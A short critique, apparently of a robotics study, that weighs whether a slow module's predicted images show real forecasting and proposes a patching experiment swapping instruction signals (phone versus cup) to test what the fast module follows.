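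The researchers say this proves that the slow module predicts changes instead of just reconstructing the present. The pictures support that conclusion for the examples shown, though a score across many scenes would be stronger evidence. The module was designed to produce this resemblance, so it doesn't reveal an unexpected kind of plan. The resemblance also can't show whether the fast module follows the prediction or relies mainly on its own view of the scene.

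Patching could test this. The researcher would keep the robot and scene the same, but replace the signal for "pick up the phone" with one recorded from the same starting position under an instruction to pick up a cup. If the fast module follows the signal, the arm should reach for the cup. Moving the cup after recording the signal would show whether the signal specifies an object or a place. If it specifies the object, the arm should reach for the cup in its new position.
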